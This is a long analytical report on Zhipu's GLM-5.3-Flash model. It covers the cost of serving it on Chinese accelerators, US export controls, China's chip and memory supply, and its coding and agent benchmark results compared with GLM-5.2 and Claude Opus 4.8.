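A low chip price doesn't guarantee a low cost per token either. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* compares Nvidia and AMD accelerators running the larger GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's were up to five times as cost-efficient, and AMD's would still have been less cost-efficient if the chips had been free.

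Electricity is part of the reason. Alderson estimates that a 910C produces about a fifth as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which could raise electricity's share of a cluster's costs from 10–20% to around half. He calls the factor of five a judgement, and it depends partly on his figure of 96 gigabytes of memory per chip. If vLLM-Ascend's figure of 128 gigabytes is right, the chip can serve more users at once and the gap should be smaller.

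In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's inference cost per token fell by about 80% from the start of the year, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). That figure covers the whole company and does not separate any savings from cheaper chips from those due to better models and software. Zhipu's cost of sales rose to 702 million yuan over the same period, mainly because of fees for computing services, so it seems to rent at least some of its computing power. If it rents the Chinese chips too, its cost per token depends on the rental price, which may include discounts or subsidies.

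To check the claim of cost parity, an outsider would need at least these figures:

- **The chip model**, or the mix of models, with its memory and hourly cost.
- **Throughput** in tokens per second per chip, with cached input, new input and output counted separately, and the speed for each user.
- **Power use**, including cooling and networking. At 600 watts each, Alderson's estimate for a 910C, 100,000 chips would draw 60 megawatts before either.
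- **Utilization**, because idle chips also cost money. Parity at full load could disappear at the low average load of the trial.
- **The Nvidia baseline**: which GPU, which software and what hourly price.

llm-d published most of this for GLM-5.2. Its test used 64 Nvidia H200 accelerators at US$2.71 an hour each and gave every user 37 to 41 tokens per second. The cost came to US$0.05 per million input tokens and US$3.55 per million output tokens, assuming constant demand. Zhipu could publish the same calculation for its own cluster without naming the supplier.

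### GLM-5's results on Huawei chips and later measurements

Zhipu made a similar claim in February, when *GLM-5* reported that one Chinese server matched "dual-GPU international clusters" and cut deployment costs for long texts by 50%. The quoted phrase could mean two GPUs or two servers full of them. Two H200s are unlikely, because together they have 282 gigabytes of memory, and GLM-5 needs more than 370 even at 4 bits per parameter. Zhipu gave no throughput and did not name the foreign chips, so this result cannot support its later claim about Flash.

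Public settings for Huawei's hardware allow a rough check. SGLang's *GLM-5.2* describes a system of 32 A3 cards, with three groups for prefill and one for decode. The target is 50 milliseconds per output token for requests with 16,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. SGLang's test command sends up to 64 requests at a time. If all 64 ran at the target speed, the system would generate 1,280 tokens per second and process almost 22,000 input and output tokens per second in total, or about 680 per card. The test uses random text, so almost no input comes from a cache.

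That would be about eight times as many uncached tokens per card as Zhipu's chips probably averaged during the trial, even though that model has more than twice as many active parameters as Flash. This supports Zhipu's statement that Chinese chips handled all the traffic, at least if many of those chips were Huawei's.

It provides much less information about cost. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* lists 52,305 tokens per second for each accelerator in Nvidia's GB300 system, running GLM-5.3 on agent tasks. Most of the input in such tasks comes from the cache, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 680 per card. A fair comparison would run the same requests at the same speed per user on both kinds of chip. Alderson writes that nobody has independently verified Zhipu's claim. He also finds Zhipu's own service noticeably slower than those of Western companies hosting the same weights, so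 any parity in cost may come with slower answers.

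## What the chip claim shows about China's chip supply and US export controls

Since 2022, the US has used export controls to try to deny Chinese companies the computing power they need to build and run the most capable AI models. Zhipu's cluster shows that these controls did not stop a company on the Entity List from serving a strong medium-sized model to heavy traffic. It doesn't show that China can train such models without Nvidia, because Zhipu has not disclosed which chips trained Flash. Nor does it show that China can make enough accelerators, and by September 2026 a memory shortage had led Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to raise their prices sharply.

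### What the US restricts

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most advanced accelerators to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened the rules several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models. Zhipu's claim that it serves GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese-made chips concerns only deployment.

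The US also restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to roughly the HBM2E generation and newer. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US dominate the market. Chipmakers can use slower memory instead, but it is unsuitable for serving leading language models on a large scale, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025).

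Other export controls cover chipmaking machines. China has no working source of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and Alderson thinks its factories cannot get much below the "7-nanometre" class without them. He doubts that China will produce these machines in volume before 2030. The controls on older equipment are looser. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US rules six months late or never, and that Chinese companies use the delay to stockpile equipment.

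### The H20, the H200 and the November rule

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with plenty of memory but much less computing speed than the H100. The US banned it in 2025 and then agreed to license it, while Beijing pressed large Chinese technology companies not to buy it.

President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, struck a deal on the more powerful H200. Nvidia routed the chips through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). He had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's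 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, just before Flash came out. Their US licenses are thought to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but most must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China.

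Two days later, a new rule restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. They had been renting advanced Nvidia chips there, and ByteDance had trained models on a US cloud. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a license to supply any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 provides about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

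Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or end the service. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the US. SemiAnalysis has counted US$12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

This makes a cluster of Chinese chips more valuable to Zhipu than it was in August. US officials can cut off Zhipu's access to a rented data centre in Malaysia, but not to the accelerators it already uses in China.

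### The case that the release weakens the controls

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that without export controls, China would already be serving its models at scale on Huawei's Ascend chips. Less than a year later, Zhipu reported large-scale serving on Chinese chips, probably including Ascends. The company says this proves domestic chips can fully support frontier inference, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos*.

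SemiAnalysis responded on X that the release was another test of the "CUDA moat". Developers have spent years writing kernels and tools for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and a company that switches to other chips has to replace many of them. Zhipu did this for Flash with the help of an agent based on GLM-5.3. If AI agents can write much of the missing software, Nvidia's head start becomes less valuable, and a policy that relies on Chinese companies having trouble with other chips becomes less effective.

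Flash's design also makes the export controls on memory somewhat less effective. Its KV cache is 4.44 times smaller per layer than GLM-5.3's by Zhipu's count, so the same amount of HBM can serve more long conversations. Alderson objects that US companies can use efficient models too, so the ratio between the two countries' hardware stays the same. That ratio matters if the countries are racing, but a Chinese hospital that wants a good coding model cares more about whether the service exists at all.

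SemiAnalysis's reaction is weaker evidence than it looks because the firm repeated Zhipu's statement on cost without measuring the cost itself. It also treated the announced capacity of 100 trillion tokens a day as actual traffic, and contrasted this with the view that only the top laboratories have that much computing power, according to 龙.

In SemiAnalysis' own comparison on GLM-5.3, however, Nvidia was up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD. SemiAnalysis calls that result a snapshot of AMD's open-source software, which is improving quickly. Still, AMD had not caught up with Nvidia on that software, despite having full access to advanced factories and memory. By Alderson's account, AMD, Google and Amazon all have competitive inference chips, so serving a model without Nvidia is no longer unusual. Zhipu's achievement was to do it with chips from a country under export controls.

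### Why training is harder than serving

A serving cluster runs largely independent copies of a model. Flash fits on one server with eight large accelerators, and if that server fails, only its users have to wait. In training, thousands of chips work on a single copy and exchange results at every step, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others. Training also takes more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter, its correction and running averages of its corrections. For Flash, that comes to about 5 terabytes, compared with 329 gigabytes for the standard download.

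In 2025, using Huawei's Ascend chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, R2, and DeepSeek could not get acceptable performance from them, according to Patel and colleagues. The cause could have been the chips, Huawei's software or the network connecting the chips. A skilled team could therefore fail with Ascend chips in 2025, but Zhipu had another year of improvements to draw on.

Serving a model on Chinese chips also doesn't show which chips trained it. Anthropic developed Claude 4 on Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offered it on those and on Amazon's Trainium chips. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese companies to mix hardware too, training on Nvidia chips and serving on both Ascends and H20s. They reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot trained mainly on Nvidia chips and would continue to.

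The line between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, because most of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. A cluster that can only serve models could therefore still speed up post-training, which produced all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2. Zhipu has not said whether it uses its Chinese chips this way.

### What is known about the chips that trained GLM-5 and Flash

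Articles published soon after GLM-5's release in February 2026 said that Zhipu had trained it entirely on Huawei chips. One of them, *GLM-5* on the site Intelligibberish, specifies 100,000 Ascend 910Bs and Huawei's MindSpore software. That number happens to match Zhipu's later figure for serving Flash, so the two are easy to confuse.

A similar article on Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, attributes the claim to Reuters. But Reuters wrote that Zhipu developed the model using Chinese chips "for inference". The word "developed" probably caused the misunderstanding. Digital Applied reports that Zhipu confirmed GLM-5 can be deployed on a range of Chinese chips.

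| Model | What Zhipu has stated | What others have claimed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | It can run on seven Chinese chip platforms | Huawei chips did all the training |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Chinese chips handle all requests to Zhipu's own service | The serving chips come from Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads |

Zhipu has not identified the training hardware for either model, and Flash's size doesn't show which chips were used. Pre-training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would need nine days. Ten thousand Ascend 910Cs would need about 15 days, assuming their peak 16-bit speed is half of Alderson's 8-bit estimate and they run at 30% of that peak. Keeping them at 30% for two weeks without interruption would be difficult.

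Either cluster would be small by current standards. Zhipu could have trained Flash on Nvidia chips bought before January 2025 or rented abroad, on Chinese chips, or on both.

### How many accelerators China makes

Companies shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to market researcher IDC's figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia supplied 2.2 million (55%) and Chinese companies 1.65 million (41%). Huawei shipped 812,000, about half of the Chinese companies' total. SemiAnalysis had forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000.

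The market researcher TrendForce expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). In December 2025, it had forecast only about 50%, with nearly 30% going to imports such as Nvidia's H200 (TrendForce, 2025). Much of the difference arose because the expected H200s mostly did not arrive.

Chinese chipmakers' market share can therefore rise even while China is short of accelerators. TrendForce expects Chinese shipments of high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That growth would raise the 1.65 million cards of 2025 to about 3 million. If these were 90% of the market, the total would be about 3.4 million, fewer than in 2025. This calculation is rough because TrendForce counts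 only high-end chips and IDC may count more.

Buyers expect a slower shift. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* cites a Bloomberg survey in which executives at Chinese companies expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30%. This figure and the 90% forecast may both be right, because budgets can include chips located abroad and Nvidia's chips cost more per unit.

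### Memory as the limit on output

Huawei can get more processors than it can equip with memory. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, less than half the number they expected Huawei to make in 2025. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had unlimited HBM.

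SemiAnalysis published newer figures in June 2026. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expected CXMT's HBM capacity to rise from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to almost 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. A wafer is the silicon disc from which chips are cut. They put the yield at only about 25%, because 35% of the memory chips work and 70% of the stacks made from those work. If capacity rises steadily and each wafer holds about 500 chips, CXMT would make some 3.3 million stacks from its 2026 wafers, enough for about 400,000 Ascend 910Cs, though some of the stacks would not be ready until 2027.

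CXMT also has a financial reason to make less HBM. It earns higher margins on ordinary memory and gets more than three times as many bits from each wafer, and the worldwide shortage has made that memory very profitable. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM anyway.

Other forecasts for 2026 are much higher. DIGITIMES expected Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators, more than half of them from Huawei. Stockpiled and smuggled memory could help close the gap. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks that China obtained from abroad, mostly from Samsung before the December 2024 controls took full effect. Wang and colleagues describe a later route, in which intermediaries ship partly assembled modules to China and companies there remove the HBM to use on Chinese chips.

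Huawei's 950 series uses Huawei-branded memory. Alderson calls it domestically produced, but Huawei has not disclosed who makes it. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume yet. According to TrendForce, CXMT had reportedly begun small-scale production of the newer HBM3E by September, with a large expansion planned for 2027.

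Rising chip prices suggest that the shortage is real. On 10 September, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the price of its upcoming 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (US$37,255). The price of the older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Reuters' sources attributed the increases to the cost of HBM, which Chinese buyers get through grey-market channels at several times the price paid elsewhere. Strong demand for accelerators could also raise chip prices, but it would not explain why memory costs so much more in China.

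The foreign stockpiles also mean that chips described as "Chinese-made" may contain foreign parts. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of US controls, according to Patel and colleagues. If Zhipu's cluster includes 910Cs from 2025, some of them may combine a Chinese design with processor dies made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Such stocks could supply one large cluster for Zhipu, but they would run out if China kept building more.

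### How large 100,000 chips is

| Comparison | Number of chips | 100,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese shipments, 2025 | 1.65 million | 6% |
| Huawei's shipments, 2025 | 812,000 | 12% |
| Hygon's shipments, 2025 | 83,000 | 120% |
| Chinese high-end shipments, 2026 (DIGITIMES forecast) | 2.12 million | 5% |
| 910Cs that CXMT's memory could equip, 2026 (SemiAnalysis, 2025 forecast) | 250,000–300,000 | 33–40% |

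These figures make Huawei the most likely main supplier. 快科技's *10万国产卡支持！智谱发布轻量级旗舰模型对标DeepSeek* (2026) names Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads, citing unspecified industry information. Hygon's entire 2025 output would not have filled the cluster. The 2025 figures do not list Moore Threads separately, and all the smaller vendors together account for 133,000 cards.

A cluster of this size is large for Zhipu but not exceptional in China. ByteDance is due to receive 100,000 GPUs in 2026 from Iluvatar CoreX, its third-largest domestic supplier, according to one of Reuters' sources. At the 910C's 2026 prices, 100,000 boards would cost Zhipu roughly 9 to 11 billion yuan (US$1.3 to 1.6 billion), excluding servers and networking.

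Zhipu's cluster is modest compared with US ones. xAI started its Colossus cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100s in 2024. Alderson estimates that a 910C is about 60% as fast as an H100, so Zhipu's chips would equal about 60,000 H100s. He puts the gap between the 910C and Nvidia's new Rubin chips at roughly ten to one, which would make the cluster equivalent to about 10,000 Rubins. Measured by memory bandwidth, the main bottleneck for serving, it would equal about 14,000, since a 910C has 3 terabytes per second and a Rubin has 22. These equivalents would be halved if Zhipu counted each of a 910C's two dies as a chip, and they would be higher if it uses many of the newer 950s.

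Zhipu's cluster is also small compared with the restricted Nvidia hardware already in China. SemiAnalysis puts this hardware at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI, about 25 times the 60 megawatts that 100,000 910Cs would draw. The 1.5-gigawatt figure may include cooling and other equipment, which would narrow the gap in power, but Nvidia's newer chips do more work per watt.

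## Coding and agent tests against GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8

In Zhipu's own tests, Flash is far better than GLM-5.2 at coding and agent work and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis reached the same ranking independently. But Flash generates text slowly on Zhipu's service, and by December 2026 several newer models were well ahead of it.

### Zhipu's six coding and agent tests

Zhipu compared Flash with other models on six tests in which a model works through many steps with tools. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a product page from the API seller CometAPI, lists scores for Flash and GLM-5.2 on all six tests. Most of the scores for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 come from Zhipu's earlier model card, *GLM-5.3*.

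| Test | What the model has to do | Flash | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands in a terminal | 84.3 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete long software engineering tasks | 63.4 | 46.2 | 58.0 | 66.9 |
| NL2Repo | Write a whole code repository from a description in words | 56.3 | 48.9 | 69.7 (probably) | 58.0 |
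| Toolathlon Verified | Choose and combine software tools to finish a task | 78.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | Carry out office workflows across several business programs | 48.8 | 26.2 | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Finish difficult computer tasks that can take hours | 26.3 | 20.4 | about 27 | 28.5 |

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, simulates programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. If a customer writes to cancel an order, for example, the model might have to find the customer's record in Salesforce, correct a spreadsheet and notify a colleague on Slack. It has to work out which commands each program accepts. The test also checks that the model doesn't change certain things, such as other customers' records.

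Flash beats GLM-5.2 on all six tests. Its largest leads are on AutomationBench (22.6 points), Toolathlon (18.5) and DeepSWE (17.2). It also beats the much larger GLM-5.3 on Toolathlon and AutomationBench.

Flash beats Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, Toolathlon and AutomationBench, and trails it very slightly on Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam. Opus 4.8 seems to be 13 points ahead on NL2Repo, but this is the least certain score in the table because Zhipu's comparison has gaps in that row. If the score is right, Flash is a good substitute for Opus 4.8 for changing an existing program, but a weaker one for writing a large program from scratch.

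Zhipu gave GLM-5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam as 23.8 in the GLM-5.3 model card, but as 20.4 in the later Flash comparison. Opus 4.8's score rose from 25.7 to about 27. With the earlier scores, Flash's lead over GLM-5.2 shrinks from 5.9 points to 2.5, and Flash is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The test has 105 tasks, so each one is worth almost a point.

Zhipu also reports results on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test of very hard academic questions. With tools, Flash scored 55.3, against 54.7 for GLM-5.2 and 57.9 for Opus 4.8. Flash improved on GLM-5.2 much less in academic knowledge and reasoning than in agent work.

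The other test, GDPval-AA v2, covers office tasks such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis runs it by comparing two models' results for the same task and turning the outcomes into Elo ratings, as in chess. Flash has 1773, according to Eden AI, against 1582 for Opus 4.8 and 1504 for GLM-5.2. If the difference between two ratings is D, the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is

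P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

By this formula, Flash should beat Opus 4.8 in about 75% of comparisons and GLM-5.2 in about 82%. This is Flash's clearest lead over Opus 4.8 in any of these tests, and Zhipu did not do the grading.

Zhipu published the weights on Hugging Face, where the evaluation section of the model's page lists 84.3 for Terminal-Bench and 63.4 for DeepSWE. These are Zhipu's own scores, though they can look independent there. *Add evaluation results*, the Hugging Face proposal for these entries, takes them from Zhipu's chart.

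### The half-point gap on Z.ai Code Bench

The claim that Flash nearly matches Opus 4.8 at coding refers mainly to a seventh test, Z.ai Code Bench v1.0. Zhipu wrote and runs this test and keeps its tasks private. At maximum effort, Flash scored 29.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 29.5. Flash also beat GLM-5.2 at every effort level, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

Because the tasks are private, other developers cannot train on them, and the answers cannot leak into a model's training text. But Zhipu can see them. Even if it never trained on the tasks, it may have chosen between versions of Flash partly by how they scored on the tasks, which would favour Flash over any outside model.

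A half-point difference is also too small to rank the two models. If the score is the share of tasks solved and the test has 200 tasks, half a point is one task. The random error in each model's score would be about 3 points, so Opus 4.8 could be several points better or worse than Flash.

Zhipu ran the test in Claude Code, which could help Opus 4.8, since Anthropic develops the model and the tool together. But Zhipu sells its Coding Plan to people who use it with tools like Claude Code, so it had good reason to train Flash for them too.

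The public tests are better evidence of near-parity because developers can repeat them. Ben Davis repeated DeepSWE during the anonymous trial and found Flash about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting.

### How the harness, effort level and token budget change scores

A model's test score depends on the settings it was run with. Zhipu lists the settings for GLM-5.3 in detail in the footnotes to its scores, and it probably used similar settings for Flash.

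The harness determines which tools the model has, how much of a command's output it receives and what happens when the conversation gets too long. Zhipu ran DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Claude Code, which has many more features. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench in a harness called Terminus-2 and 82.7 in Claude Code, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Zhipu used the lower score in its comparison. If Flash ran in Claude Code, as GLM-5.3 did, about half of its 3.3-point lead over GLM-5.2 comes from the harness. The leads of 17 to 23 points on other tests are too large to explain this way.

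The effort level sets how long the model reasons before it acts or answers. GLM-5.3 and Flash have three levels: low, high and max. Artificial Analysis has tested GLM-5.3 at two of them on the current version of its index, as shown in *GLM-5.3*:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23 | 63.3 million | 15.0 minutes |
| Max | 32 | 135 million | 26.5 minutes |

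The nine-point difference between low and max effort is more than twice the gap between GLM-5.3 and Flash at max, so users who lower the effort to save time probably won't get the published scores. Zhipu recommends max for Flash, and users cannot switch its reasoning off.

Many coding tools also offer "medium" and "xhigh" reasoning effort settings, which Flash does not support. A user complained in the Hugging Face thread *Please map reasoning effort levels* that people have to change the setting by hand in every session.

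More effort does not always produce a better score. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports scores for Claude Opus 5.5 at xhigh effort and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high effort, because each model scored best at that setting.

Token and time budgets matter most on long tasks. Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 a context of 400,000 tokens on DeepSWE and 1 million on Agents' Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it limited each response to 65,536 tokens, which would have cut off a model that needed to reason for longer than that before its next command.

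A time limit penalises slow models in the same way. Zhipu allowed six hours per task on DeepSWE. Flash can write at most 1.1 million tokens in that time at the 52 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, while GLM-5.3 can write 2.5 million at the 115 per second that Zhipu assumes for it. On one cybersecurity test, where Zhipu adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six.

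### Why Artificial Analysis's score fell from 57 to 28

Artificial Analysis gave Flash 57 points on its Intelligence Index in August and 28 in November. The model's weights were the same both times, but the firm had replaced most of the index's tests with harder ones, and every model's score fell.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 (August) | Version 4.3 (autumn) | Version 5 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 44 | 32 |
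| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 | 42 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 (on version 4.1) | 42 | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 34 | none |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a score of 56 in June, on version 4.1. In August, version 4.1.1 changed the AI models that grade some answers and updated one test, which moved most models by less than a point, according to the announcement. GLM-5.2 gained somewhat more. It scored 51 in July, and a comparison by the software developer Willison (2026) implies 53 in mid-August. Opus 4.8 may also have gained a point or two, so Flash was level with it but not clearly better.

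In late October, when the index still seems to have been at version 4.3, Opus 4.8 scored 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*. Flash had the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 34, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do GLM-5.2 (Max)*, so Flash's lead over it had doubled from four points to eight.

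A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 20% to 45%. If Flash had been tuned mainly to the older public tests, its score should have dropped more than its rivals' scores. It dropped 15 points, compared with 14 each for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 19 for GLM-5.2.

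Neither Opus 4.8 nor GLM-5.2 has a score on version 5, so the score of 28 does not allow a direct comparison with either model. Artificial Analysis marks both as deprecated on its *Claude Opus 4.8* and GLM-5.2 pages and recommends their successors.

### What changed in the index

The index is a weighted average, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers a model's score even if the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis replaced easy tests with hard ones in three main steps.

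In September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which the best models had almost reached the maximum score. It added GDP.pdf, in which a model answers questions about long professional documents. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and the best model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, met them all on 33.2% of tasks. Version 4.2 also added AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files.

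Artificial Analysis explains that version 4.3 of the index replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Zhipu's test, Flash scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 37.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a slightly later edition than 4.0. The benchmark counts for 10% of the index, so a drop of that size lowers the total by almost 5 points.

The same update added a version of AutomationBench with 657 private tasks. A model that completes three of four objectives gets 75% for the task, but it gets nothing if it also does something forbidden. GLM-5.3 came third with 62.2%, behind GPT-6 Astra (68.5%) and Grok 4.6 (66.7%). This ranking makes Zhipu's AutomationBench results more believable, though it supports Flash's only indirectly, because Flash and GLM-5.3 scored almost the same on the public tasks.

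Version 5 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge (Raschka, 2026). It replaces another coding test with FrontierCode, in which models change open-source programs and get no credit if they fail any essential check. A science version of Terminal-Bench counts for 15% of the total.

Some scores are also low because of how Artificial Analysis converts them. For AA-Briefcase, it turns an Elo rating R into a share of the maximum:

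score = (R − 500) / 2000

On AA-Briefcase, GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000, which converts to 25%. A model would need 2500 for full marks. The test counts for 15% of the index, according to the firm's methodology, so a rating of 1000 adds only 3.75 points. Flash's total of 28 therefore does not mean that it fails 72% of ordinary tasks.

On version 5, Flash still scores above the median of 23 for other large open-weight models. Its gap to GLM-5.3 is four points, compared with three in August and two on version 4.3.

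### Cheap but slow

*GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that Flash wrote 52 tokens per second on Zhipu's own service in Artificial Analysis's measurements. It took 42.7 minutes per index task, about three times the median of 13.8 minutes for comparable models.

Flash takes about 60% longer per task than GLM-5.3 because it writes tokens more slowly, even though it writes slightly fewer of them. Flash takes 42.7 minutes at 52 tokens per second, which works out to about 133,000 output tokens per task. GLM-5.3 takes 26.5 minutes, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its speed as 90 tokens per second, which works out to about 143,000.

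This is surprising for a model with less than half as many active parameters. The cause is more likely to be Zhipu's service than the model. Zhipu's Chinese chips have limited memory bandwidth, and the company may serve many users on each chip to keep the price down. Alderson observed that Western hosts serve the same weights faster, which fits this explanation.

The older models were faster as well. In October, Artificial Analysis measured 107 tokens per second for GLM-5.2 and 63 for Opus 4.8.

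Flash uses somewhat more output tokens than most of its competitors. On version 5 of the index it used 124 million, against a median of 106 million. In August it had used 150 million, against 110 million for comparable models, according to Qubrid. Totals from different versions cannot be compared because the tasks changed. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were also wordy on version 4.3, using 180 million and 170 million tokens respectively.

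Most of this text is probably reasoning that the user doesn't need to read. For GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis counted 43,000 output tokens per task in June, of which 37,000 were reasoning. Flash users wait 89 seconds on average for the first token of the answer. That delay is a nuisance for a programmer asking a series of short questions, but it hardly matters for an agent working overnight.

A Hugging Face user reports in *疑似思考链路太长* that Flash often gets stuck in long reasoning, and gives a competition-style counting problem as an example. Generating all 120,000 tokens that the user's settings allowed would take 38 minutes at the speed Artificial Analysis measured.

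The user suspects IndexPool, the part of Flash that combines four indexer keys into one. Pooling could prevent the indexer from finding earlier steps, so the model might repeat work it has already done. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without penalising length could also cause this repetition. Running the same problems with and without pooling would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the model would first need some retraining to work without pooling.

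### Epoch AI and other outside tests

Several organisations have run Flash on their own tests. The model directory LLM Reference collects the results, with the tester and settings for each, in *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

| Test | Tester | What the model has to do | Flash's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | Answer difficult science questions | 90.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 17.1% |
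| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize Foundation | Work out the rule of a puzzle from a few examples | 65.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | Make changes to real programs | 31.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | The test's maintainers | Complete tasks in a terminal | 37.0% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Mercor | Carry out professional office work | 52.8% |

Flash's two results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, differ greatly depending on the test. Flash answers nine in ten GPQA questions correctly but solves only about one in six of the hardest FrontierMath problems. GPQA can no longer separate good models from one another, so Artificial Analysis dropped it. FrontierMath's problems are private, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

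On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Flash succeeded in 122 of 330 attempts (37.0%), with a margin of error of 3.6 points. A second entry with no stated effort level scored 35.5%, within that margin. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 49.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Those scores are only roughly comparable with Flash's, because the runs used an older version of the benchmark and mini-SWE-agent instead of Claude Code. Small differences therefore mean little, but Flash is clearly below Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

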